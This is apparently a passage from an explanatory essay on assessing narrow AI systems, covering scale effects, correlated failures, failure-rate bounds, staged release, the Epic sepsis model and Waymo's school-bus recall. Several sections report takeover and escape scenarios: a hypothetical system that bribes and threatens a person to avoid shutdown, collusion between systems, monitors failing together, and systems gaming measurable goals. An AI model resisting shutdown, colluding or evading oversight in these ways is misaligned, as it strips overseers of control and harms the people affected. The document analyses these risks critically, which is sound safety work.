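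These arguments concern what developers will build and customers will buy. They give no reason to think that an X-ray classifier will begin acting by itself, and Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the change. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a planning tool can find may involve using the tool itself, since it is a powerful resource. But the tool can propose this only if it can represent itself as part of the world. The Sokoban network planned routes for boxes in a game where nothing represented the network itself.

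An examiner's judgement therefore applies to a system with a particular set of permissions, and a small change to them can make the judgement out of date. If a hospital lowered the score above which the healthcare cost system identified patients automatically, the same model would make more decisions without a doctor, and the examiner would have to estimate the harm again.

The examiner also has to distinguish a narrow job from narrow abilities. A general model fine-tuned to answer insurance questions keeps most of its other abilities, and Relins and Birks warn that tailored packaging can make such a product look like a purpose-built tool. Limiting the system's own actions also doesn't limit what people do with its output. When researchers reversed the drug-design system's objective, it proposed toxic molecules that a chemist might make, although the system itself could not.

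### How many people the system reaches

A system with a narrow job can still affect many people. A biased score can affect more patients than a biased nurse on one ward, because it affects every hospital that buys it. Relins and Birks acknowledge that automation can carry a single flaw to many people at once.

A narrow system can affect people who don't use it. Gwern points out that navigation apps such as Waze only give advice, but so many drivers follow it that the apps change the traffic. They can cause *Braess's paradox*, in which a new route makes every journey slower.

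Suppose 4,000 people drive to work each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, 65 in total. An app then starts recommending a side street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time, because a driver who uses it replaces a 45-minute road with a 20-minute one. Once everyone follows the advice, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. No driver can do better by going back to a wide road, because that journey would take 85.

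The app gave every driver the fastest route available at that moment. Testing it on individual drivers would show that its advice saves time, so the extra 15 minutes would only show up in a test on the whole town.

### Whether the system can resist correction

Bengio and colleagues' argument is strongest here. A fixed classifier cannot copy itself to another computer, hide evidence or argue against being replaced. The healthcare cost model did not prevent its manufacturer from changing the label.

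*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined narrow system that does resist being switched off. In its story, society requires human approval for what general systems do in public but lets narrow ones act freely. Many narrow systems learn by imitating people and acquire human-like desires to survive. One of them, which makes social media content, emails a company to request robots to entertain its viewers. Later it works out that people might switch it off, so it uses a robot to bribe and frighten an employee of another company and gets a copy of a general system.

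Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to guard against and offer no evidence that imitation produces a drive to survive. A narrow system can pick up human habits, such as CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend, but repeating what people say about their lives is very different from planning to stay switched on. The system in the story can also negotiate, reason about its electricity supply and organise a theft, so only its job is narrow. The story is more convincing as a warning about how systems are labelled. In it, companies pass off general systems as narrow ones to avoid the rules, and the line between the two is always a matter of judgement.

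Collusion between narrow systems is a more realistic concern. Bengio and colleagues reason that if two systems can reach their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, they may do so just by pursuing those goals competently, even if nobody programmed them to. The pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high did something similar, and each was only a table of numbers, so collusion does not require general intelligence. But they could only set prices, and either firm could have switched its algorithm off.

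To escape control together, narrow systems would need complementary skills, a way to communicate, and goals that an escape would serve. This remains hypothetical, but an examiner can still assess connected systems as a single system. If one system drafts payment requests and another approves them, together they can pay out money, which neither can do alone.

A system's faults can persist even if it does not resist correction. For example, the institutions that commissioned the audit of the Latin American child-welfare model never released the audit. Sometimes correction is no longer possible. Aguirre notes that once developers release a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can usually remove its safeguards.

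### Could many measured goals add up to a catastrophe?

No single narrow system seems able to resist its owners, but many systems together might make a society hard to correct. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a scenario of this kind, starting from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and goals that they cannot, such as preventing crime. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to pursue, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work.

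In the story, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies make profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to understand, and millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any major fix. People gradually lose influence over the future, perhaps without ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

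Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, read this as a claim about narrow systems that do not act as agents. He objected that such systems learn from quick feedback, but someone who commits extortion may not be arrested for months, so a narrow system could hardly learn by trial and error which kinds of extortion go unpunished. He added that hiding police failures from determined investigators would take general reasoning and long-term planning. He also thought a system capable of that could probably follow a loosely worded instruction, so developers would have less need to train it on a crude measure.

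Ngo also doubted that competition would force institutions to hand over so much power. Police forces and government departments respond weakly to public pressure, large technology companies have large cash reserves, and governments regulate finance and healthcare to prevent much smaller harms. He expected the many systems to push in different directions and mostly cancel each other out, but he accepted that there might be a race to the bottom in some areas, such as addictive news feeds.

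Christiano replied that his argument did not depend on whether the systems were narrow or agentic. The systems he had in mind understand the world in detail, but people choose them by trial and error, judging them by their results because they do not understand how the systems work. His argument also did not require competition to become fiercer. If measurable goals are easier to pursue, organisations that pursue them will do better and gradually control more of the world's resources.

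A news feed may make people more polarised, but Christiano thought this steered society only in the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Testing different versions of a feed on many users over long periods, and keeping whichever produced a chosen result, would come much closer to what he meant by steering.

Ngo then added a note to his essay saying he no longer fully endorsed the section, since Christiano seemed not to have intended that reading. Others had made the same mistake. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT “narrow”*, a later comment by one of them, corrects it.

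The two continued to disagree about measurement. Ngo distinguished feedback that is easy enough to collect for training from evidence about a system already in use, which takes people much more effort to gather. A system trained only on the first would have had no practice at gaming the second, and he expected thousands of researchers to spend years studying the most powerful systems. Christiano expected developers to keep adjusting their training until systems also did well on the second. He gave the example of a system trained on how people judge its results after a week and selected on how they judge them after a year. It could do well on both measures without actually caring about the next century, and so still go wrong later.

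Ofria's digital organisms support Christiano's side of this dispute, because eliminating those that failed a test was enough to produce organisms that gamed it. Ngo would answer that such selection takes many rounds, and that judging systems over a year leaves time for very few. He thought selection on this timescale would be weak compared with deliberate design. To account for both points, an examiner can keep some measures out of training and replace them once developers have used them to reject several versions.

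Christiano's story therefore does not show that narrow systems could add up to a catastrophe, and Ngo's objections are still good reasons to doubt that they could. The weakest of these objections is that the systems' effects would cancel out. Two shops that use pricing algorithms both gain from higher prices, and companies with competing feeds all gain from holding people's attention, so systems with similar owners may well push in the same direction. That can harm a great many people even if no system plans to resist correction.

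### When many copies fail alike

Two products can harm the same number of people on average but differ greatly in their worst year. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to set drug doses, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing dangerously in any year. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals will have one each year, and the number will almost always be between 2 and 20. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, all 1,000 will fail together about one year in 100, and none will fail in the other years. The average is still 10 a year, but patients can go to another hospital when 10 stop using their systems and can't when all 1,000 do.

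Most real cases lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two hospitals, n the number of hospitals and p the chance of failure, then

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is about 3 hospitals when ρ is 0 and about 32 when ρ is 0.1. Even a weak correlation between failures therefore makes a very bad year far more likely, however narrow the system is.

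*What failure looks like* describes how failures might also spread. In its second part, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions unlike their training. Their failures disturb other systems, which fail in turn. If each failure causes R more on average, and R is below 1, one failure leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − R)

failures, including itself. That is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R reaches 1, the cascade can continue until few working systems remain. Christiano calls the result a "correlated automation failure". The most dangerous systems in his account seek influence and stop cooperating once people could no longer recover, which requires more understanding than a narrow system has. But the cascade itself does not require any system to have a goal.

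In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) considered what would happen if many systems failed at once. He imagined a world where AI runs factories, data centres and law enforcement, and does most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A shared fault could then disable the monitors along with the systems they monitor. He thought people would probably have survived if every deep learning system in use in 2023 had failed at once. When an audience member asked about PID controllers, simple devices that hold a temperature or a speed steady, he agreed that much simpler machines could also cause a disaster by failing together. He said, for example, that if every car failed, that might be enough to kill everyone.

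Christiano offers scenarios, not measurements, so an examiner cannot learn from them how large ρ is for any real product. Experiments on narrow systems give some indication of what raises ρ. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies trained with different random seeds often had different faults, so if each hospital trained its own copy, some of the failures would be independent. But a supplier normally trains one model and sends it to every customer, so every copy has the same faults.

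Buying from several suppliers helps less if they use the same data. Three different methods learned the asthma rule from the same hospital records. Even separate training may not be enough, since the strategy that beat KataGo also won some games against two other Go programs. An examiner should ask each supplier which base model and data it used, run the cases that break one product on the others, and find out whether hospitals could still set doses by hand if they had to switch off all the systems at once.

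## Deciding on release and monitoring afterwards

An examiner who has looked for hidden traits and found none still has to say how much that result is worth. Suppose the system fails in a share p of its uses, and each test is an independent random draw from those uses. The chance that n tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, the examiner looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

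n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, so a system that people use a million times could still fail 1,000 times. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

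The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If an examiner makes 3,000 tests by rewording 100 cases 30 times each, and the system treats every version of a case alike, only 100 of the tests are independent and the bound is 3 percent.

The tests must also resemble actual use. If a rare kind of case makes up 1 percent of the tests, then 3,000 tests include about 30 of them, and the bound for those cases alone is about 10 percent. If the tests include none, the bound does not cover them. Nor does it cover a planted trigger, which ordinary test cases will almost never contain. A clean result on unusually hard cases is encouraging, but the formula cannot turn it into a failure rate because stress tests deliberately depart from ordinary use.

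### Releasing a system in stages

Since testing alone rarely gives a low enough bound, an organisation can release a system in stages and collect evidence as it goes.

The process can start with *outside validation*, in which people other than the developer run the system on past records from places that did not contribute training data. This puts no one at risk and is fairly quick, because the outcomes are already known. It requires access to the records and the supplier's cooperation. It cannot show how people will react to the output, and old records may be more complete than the data the system receives in daily use.

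In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live cases in its intended setting, but nobody acts on its output. The trial can reveal problems such as laboratory results that arrive too late to be useful. It also measures accuracy cleanly, because the predictions cannot influence the outcomes. The main drawback is delay. If the system would have prevented ten deaths a month, a three-month silent trial results in 30 deaths that could have been prevented. A hospital also has to decide beforehand what staff should do if they notice a correct warning that was meant to stay hidden.

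A *limited release* lets some people act on the output, which is the only way to find out what happens when they do. The rule of three helps to decide how large each step should be. After n clean uses, the bound is 3/n, so in the next m uses the expected number of failures is at most about

m × 3/n = 3 × (m/n)

Releasing a system for a million uses right after 3,000 clean tests risks 1,000 failures. If the release goes in steps that each double the total number of uses, each step risks about 3 failures, and nine clean steps are enough to pass a million. This is slow, and someone has to check for failures at every step. A small release can also miss harms that appear only at scale, such as a traffic jam that forms when every driver follows the same app.

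Full release brings the whole benefit but exposes everyone to any remaining fault. The organisation should therefore decide beforehand when it would withdraw the system, who will count the failures and how staff would work without it. The rule for withdrawal should be based on harm to people, because a model can become more accurate while doing more damage.

Any such rule will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the organisation accepts an average of one failure a week and withdraws the system if it fails four times in a week. If failures occur independently, a system that averages one a week will reach four in about 2 percent of weeks, or roughly once a year. A system that averages five will reach four in about 73 percent of weeks. A stricter rule would catch bad systems sooner but interrupt good ones more often.

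### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published a thorough test of it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 (67 percent). It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18 percent). Only about 12 percent of these patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight to find one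 case. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not clinically meaningful.

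According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tests at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (the top of Epic's range). Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined the outside studies of this model and four other Epic tools.

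| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of these gaps may reflect the choice of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, who are harder to tell apart than a mixed group of patients, and the third found an AUC of 0.82. But the deterioration tool matched Epic's figure, so performance does not always drop in outside tests, and a hospital cannot tell from the supplier's number whether it will.

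Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a consensus clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it did better at every site.

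Alerts are still a burden. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching one case that would begin within 12 hours took 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, this excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases from the study.

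Hospital staff were already acting on the new model's alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt those orders. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that testing both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. A silent trial is therefore much easier before the first release than after it.

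The study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives. Despite the better evidence, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

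Waymo explained the fault in a filing that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

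The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so the cars' earlier record, which NHTSA put at more than 100 million miles by July, was weak evidence about the new software. When applying the rule of three, the count of failure-free trials (n) has to restart at zero after an update that changes relevant behaviour.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The public learned of the problem from a video from Atlanta that showed a car going around a stopped bus as children got off. NHTSA opened an investigation that month and judged that earlier incidents were likely, given how far the cars had driven. The video also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally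 passing school buses*. In a letter to Waymo, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo installed an update to fix the problem between November 5 and 17. It wrote to the district on November 5 that updates were in place, but five of the 19 violations came after that letter. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update. In December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded the update Waymo had already installed, so no car had to go back to a workshop. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

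The district's cameras offered a way to test the repair. If violations had still averaged 1.5 a week, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance of two school weeks without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so a few such weeks would have been good evidence that the repair worked. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count rose from 20 when Waymo announced the recall to 24 by mid-January. That period included the holidays and was too short to tell whether the rate had fallen, but the violations had clearly not stopped.

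The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of these violations, which had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Neither fixing the car's priorities nor testing its software alone could have prevented this, so the car needed to be tested together with the people who advise it.

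The violations may also have had other causes. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. The defect described in the recall cannot explain any before the August release.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not prove that the repair had no effect, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. To tell whether the rate fell, we would need the number of incidents and the amount of driving in each period, but the total count is confidential, according to Bot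 Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although a car can break the law without being cited.

Waymo also said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. People do pass stopped school buses too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. The comparison is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it does not show that the update fixed the problem.

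The district had asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons of school days, a much smaller step than a full withdrawal. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. The pause would have cost Waymo some fares at busy times, but it would have protected children while the company and the district checked the repair. If Waymo and the district had agreed on a withdrawal rule before the service began, the decision would not have depended on the company's confidence in its own work.

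### Incident records and legal duties

Examiners can learn from failures elsewhere only if someone records them. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and many entries rely on news stories, which suit events that a camera can capture, such as a car passing a school bus. The database is much less likely to include a patient whose sepsis a model missed, because the family and the doctor see what looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. The 1,709 missed cases in Michigan came to light only when researchers counted them. The database also doesn't record how often people use each system, so nobody can calculate failure rates from it.

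Recalls come from manufacturers and regulators, who have better access to technical details. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration publishes recalls of medical devices, including those that use AI. But someone first has to notice a defect and trace it to the device, which is difficult when a model is merely less accurate at one hospital than at another. These recalls also don't cover software that the law does not treat as a medical device. Finally, a recall notice describes the manufacturer's remedy, which may not work. Anyone who read only Waymo's December filing would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

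The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Suppliers of these systems will have to assess risks before release, monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

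Even then, a supplier will have to report harm only if it finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A hospital would have had to compare many patients to find such a link for the asthma rule or the sepsis model, because no single patient's record would have shown it. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out many narrow systems, such as the algorithms that set prices in shops.
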